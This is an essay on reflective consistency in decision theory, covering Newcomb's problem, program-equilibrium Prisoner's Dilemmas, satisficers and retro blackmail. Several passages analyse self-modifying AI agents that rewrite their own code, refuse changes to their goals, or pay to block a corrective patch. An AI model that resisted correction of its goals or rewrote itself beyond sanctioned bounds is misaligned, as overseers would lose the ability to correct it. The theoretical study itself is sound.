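# Reflective consistency for agents that can read their own decision procedure and their opponents'

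## Decision procedures that can be read

A decision procedure is the rule or program that turns an agent's beliefs, goals and observations into a choice. A human's procedure is mostly hidden, even from the person using it, but a computer program's procedure is text that can be read by its author, by an opponent who obtains a copy, and by the program itself, which can perhaps also rewrite it. A procedure is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it, and can examine and replace it, would not prefer a different one. Philosophers and game theorists study which procedures pass this test, as do logicians, because theorems about proof soon become relevant when programs reason about programs.

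The simplest case is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each program either cooperates or defects, and the table gives the row program's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes defection as destroying 2 units of the opponent's utility to gain 1 for oneself. The two programs play once, so neither can punish the other later, and each is designed to maximize only its own payoff. Before play, each receives the other's source code (the text its author wrote) and detects that it matches its own. Both are deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output.

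There seem to be conclusive reasons both to defect and to cooperate. Defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the other program does. But two identical deterministic programs with identical inputs must act alike, so the only possible outcomes are 2, 2 if they cooperate and 1, 1 if they defect. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, thought it rational to defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be". Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, answer that a player whose opponent is guaranteed to act identically does better to cooperate.

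A program also might not keep the rule that produced its answer. A program that defects can work out from its own text that it will earn 1 against every copy of itself, whereas a different text would have earned 2. If it can edit its text, it has a reason to do so.

Game theorists call contests of this kind program games, and call a pair of programs a program equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing only their own program. Researchers have also begun to run these games as experiments. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), large language models write the competing programs, which parse the opponent's code and adapt to it.

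### Expected utility, acts and policies

Both arguments about the twin programs are attempts to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability if the agent performs the act.

An act's expected utility depends on how likely each outcome is if the agent performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat the result as settled when studying affects it. An argument that one act is better "whatever happens" is safe only if the act makes no difference to what happens. Suppose that passing is worth 10 to him, that studying costs him 1, and that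 it raises his chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.9. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, against 4 for not studying.

But an act can make a difference to what happens, or only to what one should expect to happen. A coin of unknown bias that lands heads gives some evidence that the next toss will be heads too, though it does nothing to bring that about. The two main decision theories part company here. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability:

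V(a) = Σ P(o | x, a) · u(o)

Here *a* is an act, *x* is what the agent has observed, *o* runs over the possible outcomes and *u* gives their utilities. The agent picks the act with the highest V, which amounts to asking which act would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about:

U(a) = Σ P(o | x, do(a)) · u(o)

The operator *do* comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply it, one takes a diagram of what causes what, sets the act to *a* by hand, recalculates everything causally downstream of the act, and leaves everything else unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) write both theories with this operator in *Functional Decision Theory*. Lewis's older formula is U(a) = Σ P(K) · u(K and a), where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts. In ordinary cases the versions of CDT recommend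 the same acts.

For the twin programs, let *p* be the probability that the other program cooperates. Neither program's act causes the other's, so under CDT *p* is the same whichever act the agent considers. Cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1, so the CDT agent defects for every value of *p*. Under EDT, each act is conclusive evidence that the other program does the same. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so the EDT agent cooperates.

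EDT cannot evaluate an act that the agent is certain it will not perform, because the act has probability 0 and probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares's version drops such acts from the comparison. An agent that has read its own code may well be certain what it will do, and then EDT has no alternatives left to compare.

Both formulas rank acts, but it is also possible to rank policies. A policy assigns an act to every possible observation. Suppose a program can only tell whether its opponent is a copy of itself. It has two acts but four policies: always cooperate, always defect, cooperate only with copies, and cooperate only with non-copies. Whoever writes a program chooses a policy, because the text determines what the program does with every input, including inputs it will never receive.

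### Newcomb's problem

Most of the argument between EDT and CDT has been about a puzzle with one chooser and no opponent, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

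| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let *q* be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take both, and let utility be proportional to money. Then EDT gives:

V(one box) = 1,000,000q

V(both boxes) = 1,001,000(1 − q) + 1,000q = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q

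One box is worth more than both when 2,000,000q exceeds 1,001,000, or when *q* exceeds 0.5005. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one box is worth $990,000 and both are worth $11,000. Under CDT, the predictor's accuracy does not affect the choice, because nothing the agent does now can change whether the money is in the opaque box. If *p* is the probability that the box is full, one box is worth 1,000,000p and both are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so the CDT agent takes both boxes at every *q*.

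A predictor barely better than a coin toss is therefore enough to make the theories disagree. Nozick doubted that people would feel the conflict at such low accuracy, and presumed that at 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. The statistician Radford Neal (2026) disagrees in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, where he expects that many people would still take one.

Lewis showed that the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In the table for the two programs, a player gets 1 for defecting, whatever the other does, and another 2 if the other cooperates. The 1 corresponds to the visible $1,000 and the 2 to the million, which a player gets only if the other declines its own small prize. Lewis's general threshold for a conflict between the theories is (1 + r)/2, where *r* is the small prize divided by the large one. In Newcomb's problem *r* is 0.001, so the threshold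 is 0.5005. In the Prisoner's Dilemma *r* is 0.5, so an EDT agent cooperates when it thinks the other player is more than 75% likely to act as it does. At 90%, cooperation has an evidential value of 1.8 and defection 1.2.

Lewis also holds that no one has to make a prediction in advance. The million only has to depend on some process that could have been used to predict the choice and that the choice does not affect. His example is a replica of the chooser, placed in a replica of the predicament. We can't make such a replica of a human, but we can replicate a program by copying its file and running the copy.

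People still disagree about Newcomb's problem. In his 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner let Nozick answer readers' letters. Of the first 148, 89 favoured taking only the opaque box and 37 favoured taking both. Most of the others thought that the conditions were impossible or that no such predictor could exist, and five proposed to cheat. Nozick replied to the majority with a case of his own. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that causes both a taste for scholarship and a fatal disease in one's thirties. The son would rather be a scholar, but becomes a baseball player because that would be evidence that he lacks the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and most people would agree. He also conceded that a clear case does not settle an unclear one unless somebody explains why the difference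 in clarity should not matter. One possibly relevant difference is that Newcomb's predictor works from a model of how the chooser reasons, whereas the gene does not depend on any such model.

Neal reports that there is still no consensus fifty-seven years after Nozick's paper. He defends taking both boxes in every version that someone could stage today, where the predictor relies on statistical patterns among people of the chooser's type. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which he thinks would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts. The chooser could not then tell whether it was the real participant or the simulated one, whose choice causes the box to be full or empty. Neal argues that CDT itself recommends taking one box in that case.

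That exception is narrower than it might seem. An opponent with a program's source code can simulate it, and a program that receives the same inputs in a test run and in the real game cannot tell them apart. But the exception also requires the program in the test run to care what the program in the real game receives. And an opponent can predict a program without running it, by checking that two texts match or by proving a theorem about what the text does. In that case there is no simulation the CDT agent could be in, so it takes both boxes again.

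### How a program can contain its own text

To recognise a copy of itself, a program needs its own text for comparison. The rules of the game may provide that text. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, lets each program read its own source code, but points out that his results do not depend on this, because a program can reproduce its own text without being given it.

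That sounds impossible. A text that included a full copy of itself would have to include the copy's copy, and so on without end. The way round it is to store a template with a blank in it and let the program rebuild the rest:

```
T = "T = □; me = fill(T, quote(T)); if other == me: cooperate; else: defect"
me = fill(T, quote(T))
if other == me: cooperate
else: defect
```

Here *other* is the opponent's source code, quote(T) is T with quotation marks around it, and fill(T, s) writes *s* into the blank square in T. (Each line break stands for a semicolon.) The template T is the whole program with a blank in place of the quotation of T on the first line. The second line writes that quotation into the blank, so *me* is the text of the four-line program, character for character. The last two lines compare *me* with the opponent's text. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine,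 after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that for any computable task that takes a program's text as one of its inputs, there is a program that carries out the task on its own text. Because of this result, known as Kleene's second recursion theorem, a programmer can refer to "my own source code" anywhere in a program as if it were an ordinary input.

A program can have its own text without knowing what it will output. If it ran itself to find out, that run would start another, and none of them would ever finish. (Oesterheld's rules give programs that never halt a default move, such as defection.) But a program can refer to its output without knowing it, as a person can write down 6288 + 1048 before adding it up. Yudkowsky and Soares call the self-reference harmless for this reason. An agent can include a variable for "what this procedure outputs"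 in its model of the world and reason about that variable before it has a value.

### Three standpoints

People who disagree about the twin programs are often judging the same procedure from different positions, and so they differ about what is still undecided.

A designer chooses the program before anything runs. If both players will receive the same program, the designer can produce either two cooperators, who earn 2 each, or two defectors, who earn 1 each, and so will write a program that cooperates with its copy. But Soares and Fallenstein note that someone who can reprogram one of the agents after the copying, but before the agents act, should make it defect. That advice assumes that the edit stays secret. Where programs read each other's code, the other player sees the altered program and may have instructions for responding to programs that are not its copies.

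Before the situation arises, the agent is already running, with its own beliefs and goals. It knows what kind of problem is coming, but nobody has copied or examined it yet, and it can still rewrite itself. Suppose it follows CDT. If it leaves its code alone, both copies will defect and it will get 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, it will get 2. Because the rewriting happens before the copying, it causes the copy to cooperate too, so by CDT's own standard the agent should stop using CDT for this game. Similarly, an agent that turns itself into a one-boxer before Newcomb's predictor arrives causes the million to be in the box.

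At the moment of choice, the copy already exists and the opaque box is either full or empty. The CDT agent again compares 2p with 2p + 1 and defects, though neither its goals nor the payoffs have changed since the earlier moment. An EDT agent cooperates with its twin from all three standpoints, although in other problems its answers also differ between standpoints.

Researchers who study reflective consistency ask whether the designer, the agent beforehand and the agent in the moment agree about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which they need not agree, because it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take one box when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and consider it a flaw in CDT that an agent following the theory would want to stop.

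## What it means for a decision procedure to be reflectively consistent

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, calls a decision procedure reflectively inconsistent whenever its user wishes for another. For example, a CDT agent that turns itself into a one-boxer before Newcomb's predictor arrives has used CDT to choose a different procedure. The agent finds fault with CDT by CDT's own standards. Finding fault by a rival's standards would prove little, because any procedure looks bad by the standards of some rival.

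An agent can be reflectively inconsistent even if it cannot act on its wish for a different procedure. One example is a human two-boxer who thinks about Newcomb's problem in advance and regrets not being a one-boxer. Yudkowsky knew of no general method for computing the expected utility of having one procedure instead of another, so one can demonstrate inconsistency only on particular problems, by working out what each procedure would do and what would follow. The same procedure can be reflectively consistent on one problem but not on another.

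### Plans that the agent later drops

Economists have studied a narrower fault, dynamic inconsistency, since the 1950s. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) imagines a person who draws up the best plan for using a fixed stock of wealth over time, and asks whether he will stick to it if he is free to reconsider later and everything has turned out as he expected. An agent is dynamically consistent if its later choices are the ones it earlier wanted to make.

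Suppose someone always gives a weight of 1 to enjoyment this year, 0.5 to enjoyment next year and 0.45 to enjoyment the year after. In 1956 he compares 100 units of enjoyment in 1957 with 150 in 1958. These are worth 50 and 67.5 to him, so he plans to wait. In 1957 they are worth 100 and 75, so he takes the 100, though he has learned nothing new. Strotz proved that, for preferences of the kind he studied, a person is sure to keep to his plans only if he discounts the future at a constant rate. Anyone else who foresees that he will change his mind can bind his later self or choose the best plan that he will actually follow.

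According to Yudkowsky, reflective inconsistency generalises dynamic inconsistency. The planner in Strotz's 1956 paper wishes that his later self had a procedure that would wait, assuming he foresees that his preferences will change. Strotz's "spendthrift" has no such wish, because he keeps abandoning his plans without recognising that he does so. An agent can also be reflectively inconsistent without being dynamically inconsistent, since it may want a different procedure even though its preferences never change.

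### The Alphabetical Box

Yudkowsky's example is the Alphabetical Box problem. A superintelligence offers a parent a choice between box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. It will kill the parent's daughter unless the parent chooses by the rule of taking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It monitors the parent's thoughts, so the daughter still dies if the parent takes box A after calculating that this will save her.

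A human might well fail to save the child, because people can't stop themselves from considering consequences. But a program that maximises expected utility can add an exception to its own code: if it is offered two labelled boxes between 7 and 8 a.m. on 3 July 2109, it takes the alphabetically first one without calculating anything. The rewritten program takes box A, gives up $1,000 and saves the child.

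So expected utility maximisation is reflectively inconsistent on this problem. It remains dynamically consistent, because at every moment the agent prefers the living daughter to the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky does not conclude that it is more rational to alphabetise, though he would think less of a maximiser that refused to rewrite itself under such a threat. The problem rewards a particular way of thinking, and one could invent a similar problem to punish any other. *Why Reflective Stability is Important*, a short post about self-modifying AI, concedes in a footnote that even an AI with optimal code would change it if an all-powerful agent punished it for not doing so. If reflective consistency meant consistency on every conceivable problem, no agent that cared enough about its payoffs would have it.

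### Approving a different kind of successor

A property is reflectively stable when agents that have it approve only successors that have it too. This is a stronger requirement than reflective consistency. For example, a satisficer is an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility reaches some target. Suppose the target is 9 paperclips, and the agent can build either another satisficer, which would make 9, or a maximiser, which would make 20. Both reach the target, so the agent would approve either. It is reflectively consistent here because it would approve another satisficer, but satisficing is not reflectively stable because the agent would also approve the maximiser. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible is ordinarily stable, because an agent with that goal expects fewer paperclips from a successor with a different goal.

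A satisficer is sometimes not reflectively consistent. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, discusses a reader's example in which a contestant, Sally, is satisfied with an expected 9 paperclips. She will toss a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would turn down the 9 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. She can reach her target only by becoming a maximiser, so she rewrites herself as one.

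Armstrong later wrote, in *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), that satisficers are not reflectively consistent. Others say that they are. Both claims can be true if each applies only to particular problems. A satisficer approves of itself when it can reach its target without changing, and disapproves when it can reach the target only by changing.

### Acts that survive the decision to perform them

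The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for acts. He wanted to stop EDT from recommending acts that are good news but do no good. His maxim, as the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* puts it, was to choose for the person one expects to be once one has chosen. Roughly, an act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that one has decided on it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives an exact version. Act A is ratifiable when

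U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every available act B

where U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(B and K), and each K is a possible state of the things that the agent cannot influence. In words, one takes the probabilities one would have after learning that one had decided on A, and uses them to work out the causal expected utility of each act.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an agent that learns it has decided to take only the opaque box becomes 99% confident that the million is there. Taking only that box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If the agent learns that it has decided to take both, taking both is worth $11,000 and taking only the opaque box is worth $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Yet a CDT agent thinking about the problem before the prediction is made would want its procedure not to two-box.

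A procedure can also be reflectively consistent even though the act it chooses is not ratifiable. In a problem that Skyrms calls the Mean Demon, Act 1 loses 50 if the demon predicted it, Act 2 loses 100 if the demon predicted it, and either act loses nothing if the demon predicted the other. The demon is always right and the agent cannot randomise. Whichever act the agent decides on, the other then looks better, so neither is ratifiable. But an agent that takes Act 1 has no reason to want another procedure, because no other procedure would lose less.

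Ratifiability also describes the policies that a common kind of machine learning can converge to. A value-based reinforcement learner estimates how much reward each action will bring, favours the action with the highest estimate, and corrects its estimates from experience. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied such learners in environments where rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its actions. A self-driving car faces such an environment if other drivers cut it off because they know that cars of its type are timid. The paper proves that any policy the learner converges to is strongly ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting, meaning that, given that policy, no action has a higher expected reward than the ones the policy selects. The proof assumes that the learner in the limit takes only the actions it rates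 highest and that, if its policy converges, its estimates become accurate for that policy.

This can lead to poor results, as in their version of Newcomb's problem. The learner takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. The opaque box is worth 10 when filled, and the visible prize is worth 5. One-boxing earns 10*p* on average and two-boxing earns 10*p* + 5, so a policy earns 5 + 5*p* overall. The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But at every *p* the learner finds that two-boxing earns 5 more, and the only strongly ratifiable policy is always to take both, which earns 5. If the learner converges while still trying both actions, it converges to the worst policy. A learner that stops trying two-boxing can settle on one-boxing, because it never finds out that two-boxing earns more.

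A learner may also never converge. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities and dies if Death has predicted the choice. The best policy, and the only strongly ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. Bell and colleagues point out that a learner which always favours one action, apart from occasional random exploration, cannot settle on an even mixture. None of these learners considers whether another learning rule would do better, so the theorem covers what training can produce but not what an agent would choose on reflection.

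### Rules that recommend themselves

Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision rule is itself a decision problem, so one can apply the rule to that choice. Meacham makes this precise in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) using comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem. Given some beliefs and utilities, a rule is self-recommending if the strategies its users follow are among those the rule ranks best.

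Meacham's test is close to reflective consistency, but it assesses strategies, which specify only what an agent does and not how it decides. In the Alphabetical Box, an agent that calculates and one that chooses alphabetically may both take box A. They then follow the same strategy, though only the second saves the child. So the maximiser's reason for rewriting itself cannot count against the maximiser on this test.

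Meacham doubts that any decision rule should recommend itself from every point of view. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but will forget this before betting on it, would do better to follow the rule "always bet on heads" than to maximise expected utility with the beliefs she will have when she bets. This is hardly a fault in expected utility theory, so he considers only agents who expect to update their beliefs by conditional probability, keep their utilities and follow the decision rule being assessed.

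Even then EDT and CDT both fail on some problems. For CDT, Meacham uses Satan's Apple, from a paper by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one by one, ever faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, which has a value of −10 for her. One more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so at each offer Eve does better to accept, whatever she does about the others. She accepts them all and gets 1 − 10 = −9. Judging by CDT beforehand, she would prefer a rule of taking the first hundred pieces and stopping, which would give her almost 1.

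### Fair problems and Gloria

The Alphabetical Box seems like a cheat, and Yudkowsky tries to explain why. He calls a problem fair if doing worse on it than other agents reflects badly on an agent's rationality. Not every problem is fair in this sense. Suppose a gene causes both throat abscesses and a taste for chewing gum, and gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses and 99% of those who don't; among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. A carrier who chews gum is far more likely to die than a non-carrier who abstains, but she has chosen well and has no reason to want a different decision procedure, even if she wishes she had different genes.

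Yudkowsky looks instead at a problem's mechanism, the rule that determines each agent's outcome. In a decision-determined problem, the mechanism depends on nothing about the agent except what it chooses in decisions it faces at some point. Newcomb's problem qualifies because its mechanism uses only the agent's choice, once when the predictor fills the box and once when the agent chooses, regardless of whether the agent chose by calculation or by alphabetical order. The mechanism may include chance, so the predictor need not be perfect. Nozick's original version does not qualify, because his predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin.

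In an action-determined problem, the mechanism can respond only to acts the agent has already performed. An exam is action-determined if the mark depends on how much the student has studied. Newcomb's problem is not, because the predictor responds to a choice the agent has not yet made. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined.

Yudkowsky claims that CDT is reflectively consistent on action-determined problems, and that no other procedure can outperform it there. On such problems, being the sort of agent that performs an act has effects only through the act itself, so a CDT agent leaves nothing out of its calculation. In Newcomb's problem, being the sort of agent that takes both boxes also leaves one of them empty, and a CDT agent ignores this when it chooses.

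For decision-determined problems, Yudkowsky constructs an agent called Gloria. She knows the mechanism of the problem she faces, works out what outcome goes with each choice she might make, and makes the choice with the highest expected utility. In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, agents who take one box receive more on average, so Gloria takes one. She does not need to bind herself in advance, so she does equally well if she first hears of the problem after the predictor has moved. She never wishes for another procedure, because no other would get her a better expected outcome.

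Gloria passes almost by definition. Yudkowsky specifies what she gets right, given full knowledge of the mechanism, and doesn't yet explain how a program could work it out. The claim about CDT is more substantial, but it is false as stated. Satan's Apple is action-determined, since Eve's fate depends only on which pieces she accepts, but she would still want to replace CDT. The claim needs at least a restriction to finitely many choices. It also needs something like Meacham's conditions, because a CDT agent that is about to forget how the coin landed also has a reason to rewrite itself. The claim about Gloria needs a restriction too, because for any finite number of pieces there is a larger and better one, so Eve has no best choice for Gloria to find.

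A slightly wider definition of fairness also lets payoffs depend on what the agent would decide in situations that never arise, but still not on how it reaches its decisions. Even this definition excludes some games between programs that read each other's text. The four-line program described earlier cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If someone adds a space to the end of the copy, the copy still acts as the original does on every input, but the original now defects against it, so the game isn't fair for the copy's author.

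### Procedures that pass too easily

Restricting the problems protects procedures that would otherwise fail for bad reasons. There are also procedures that pass for bad reasons. Yudkowsky imagines a two-boxer so proud of his rationality that no amount of money could make up for abandoning it. Offered the chance to rewrite himself before the predictor arrives, he refuses without regret. He is reflectively consistent, but "only trivially so", because he values the procedure for its own sake, and one could make any procedure pass in the same way. An agent that always takes the alphabetically first option also passes. When it has to choose a decision theory it chooses alphabetising, since, as Yudkowsky remarks, no decision theory comes before "alphabetical". (It would have to convert if somebody founded an aardvark theory.)

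A theory that permits every option permits its own use, as Pettigrew (2023) notes in *On choosing how to choose*. A more instructive case is Maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose you know you will face a choice between two options, each with a utility between 0 and 1 in each of two possible states of the world, but you don't know what those utilities will be. In the worst case, both options give 0 in the actual state, so every decision theory gets 0. No theory is therefore better than Maximin by the worst-case standard, and Maximin recommends itself.

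Pettigrew also describes a pair of choices on which Maximin does badly. The first is between 1 for certain and a gamble worth 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 otherwise. The second is the same, except that the gamble is worth 3 if it doesn't rain and 0 if it does. Maximin chooses the certain 1 both times, for a total of 2, whereas the two gambles together yield 3 whatever the weather. Someone who used Maximin to choose a rule for this pair in advance would therefore choose a different rule. This shows that a wider class of problems isn't always a harder test. Maximin passes the test on the wide class because that class contains a hopeless case, the only case Maximin takes into account.

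Agents with very different goals can be reflectively consistent. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees that he would then kill them. An agent that wants only paperclips would likewise refuse to become one that wants something else. The entry makes the same point about prior probabilities and some decision theories. A self-improving AI that is bad at poker can be expected to get better at it, but an AI with bad goals has no motive to correct them.

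### Consistency on a stated class of problems

These cases support a criterion that names the problems it covers. A decision procedure D is reflectively consistent on a class of problems C if an agent that uses D, and expects to face problems from C, ranks no available procedure above D when it judges by D. If D works by maximising some form of expected utility, this means

EU(adopt D) ≥ EU(adopt D′) for every available procedure D′

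where the agent computes both sides in D's way, from its present beliefs about which problem in C it will face.

The agent must value outcomes and not the procedure itself, which excludes an agent that keeps two-boxing out of pride. It must also expect to keep its goals and memory, or the effects of losing them will be wrongly attributed to D. The definition must specify when the agent compares procedures, since a CDT agent has a reason to turn itself into a one-boxer before Newcomb's predictor makes its prediction but not afterwards.

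The alphabetiser still passes because it ranks procedures by name, regardless of their outcomes, so rejecting it requires a separate argument that outcomes matter. The criterion also leaves C unspecified. CDT can pass on a class of examinations and fail on a class that includes Newcomb's problem, so we can't say whether CDT is reflectively consistent without specifying the class.

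## Why causal and evidential decision theory would rewrite themselves

Newcomb's problem gives a CDT agent a reason to stop using CDT, but it doesn't settle what the agent would use instead or whether the replacement would be any good. Soares and Fallenstein examine these questions using a timeline. At t=1 the agent can rewrite itself. At t=2 somebody copies it. At t=3 each of the two agents has another chance to rewrite itself, and at t=4 they play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

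### Before and after the copying

At t=1 the agent's code is about to become the code of both players, so CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate and get 2 instead of 1. The new code must also prevent a change of mind at t=3. If the agent only resolved to cooperate and kept using CDT, each player would calculate at t=3 that it could gain 1 by defecting, so both would defect and get 1.

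Suppose the agent doesn't rewrite itself at t=1. At t=3, neither player's rewrite can affect the other's, so according to CDT, a player would get 1 less by becoming a cooperator, whatever the other does. Both players therefore keep CDT, defect and get 1 each, even though they were certain to make the same choice and would have got 2 each by rewriting themselves.

The difference from t=1 is that the agent's choice can no longer causally affect the copy's code. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A CDT agent's target changes over time even though its preferences stay the same, and at t=1 the agent would pay to prevent that change.

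A CDT agent would pay to constrain its later choice, then pay again to remove the constraint. In Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a CDT agent that expects a visit from Newcomb's predictor pays $100 to hire an assistant, who will threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the visible $1,000 behind. After the predictor has gone, the agent unexpectedly gets a chance to send the assistant away for another $100, and takes it. It would do so even if it believed that the predictor had foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If the predictor is infallible, the agent would pay up to $999,000 to hire the assistant beforehand and up to $1,000 to send the assistant away afterwards.

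Even people who would take both boxes can accept the first payment. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. The commitment turns the future self into an automaton carrying out a plan, so nobody has to defend one-boxing as a decision made on the spot. Whether wanting to be bound counts against CDT is a separate dispute.

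### The successor that CDT would build

If a CDT agent can see that CDT serves it badly and can change its own code, perhaps programmers don't need to worry about which decision theory they start it with. That depends on what the agent would replace CDT with.

According to Soares and Fallenstein, a causal decision theory agent would install a procedure that always chooses what would have been best by causal reasoning at the moment of the rewrite. Some writers call this procedure Son-of-CDT. Suppose the agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m. If somebody reads the new code at 8 and predicts what it will do, the rewrite affects that prediction, so the new procedure treats the prediction as depending on its choice. At 7 the agent could no longer influence a prediction made at 6, so the new procedure treats that prediction as fixed.

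Suppose two infallible predictors each present the agent with a pair of Newcomb boxes at noon. One examines the agent at 6 a.m. and the other at 8. At 7, the agent decides what its new code should do. It writes code that will take one box from the 8 a.m. predictor, because it will then get $1,000,000 there instead of $1,000. The 6 a.m. predictor has already filled its opaque box or left it empty, and leaving the visible $1,000 behind would not change that, so the agent adds an exception to take both of this predictor's boxes. But the predictor worked out from the old code that the agent would add this exception, and left the opaque box empty. The agent ends the day with $1,001,000, while an agent that took one box from each predictor would have $2,000,000.

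By CDT's standard at 7 a.m., such an exception is worth exactly $1,000, even though a plain rule of one-boxing is simpler and earns more. The successor will not remove the exception later, because it goes on judging by what its choices could have affected at 7. It does not want to change any further, so it is reflectively consistent, unlike CDT, though it earns only about half of what it could.

A designer would not write the exception, because neither predictor has read the code when the designer chooses it, and what each predictor puts in its box depends on that code. Rewriting itself early would bring the agent's choice closer to the designer's, but the two would still differ, because the agent's source code exists before the agent is running and can rewrite it. Anyone who keeps a copy of the original file can therefore give the agent a problem that began before it started running.

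### Blackmail with old source code

Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit this, starting with ordinary blackmail, which they call "counterfactual blackmail". An artificial agent has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code has written a virus that would crash the market, costing the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only when confident that the agent will pay.

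Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays $100 million because refusing would lose it $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, and so releases the virus. An agent that would refuse loses nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus. The problem is fair, since the researcher responds only to what the agent would decide. EDT does no better than CDT here. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a version with smaller sums, in which CDT and EDT agents both pay once the threat arrives, although both would have paid beforehand for a binding commitment to refuse.

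Refusing is not always the better policy if the researcher can make mistakes. Suppose the researcher releases the virus against every agent that would pay and, by mistake, against a fraction *e* of those that would refuse. Paying then costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million × *e* on average, so refusing is better if *e* is below two-thirds. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage, so refusing is better only if *e* is below 0.1%.

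A CDT agent that sees ordinary blackmail coming can protect itself. It rewrites itself to refuse before the researcher gets its code, which causes the researcher to leave it alone. (UDT arrives at refusal without a rewrite, because it chooses a policy before taking the threat into account.) In Retro Blackmail, however, the researcher already has a copy of the agent's original code. Only then does the agent get a chance to install a patch that would make it refuse. The researcher knows about this chance, and must predict from the old code whether the agent will take it. The table gives the agent's losses in millions of dollars:

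| | Virus released | Virus not released |
|---|---|---|
| **Install the patch and refuse** | 150 | 0 |
| **Decline the patch and pay** | 100 | 0 |

The researcher decides by studying the old code, which the patch does not alter. A CDT agent therefore assigns the same probability *q* to the virus's release whether or not it installs the patch. Its expected loss is $150*q* million with the patch and $100*q* million without it, so it declines the patch unless *q* is zero. The researcher deduces this, releases the virus and collects $100 million. If the agent were one that installs the patch, the researcher would have deduced that and not released the virus, and the agent would have lost nothing.

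A CDT agent might even pay to stay vulnerable. Suppose somebody is about to install the patch and the agent can pay to stop this. The agent expects the patch to cost it $50*q* million, which is $25 million if it thinks release is 50% likely and $50 million if it is sure of release. Soares and Fallenstein say that it could consistently be sure, and would then spend $49 million to prevent the patch. It would still pay the researcher $100 million, for a total loss of $149 million. By its own reckoning it has saved $1 million, since it expected to lose $150 million with the patch. Its beliefs also turn out to be true, since the researcher did predict that it would avoid the patch, as it expected.

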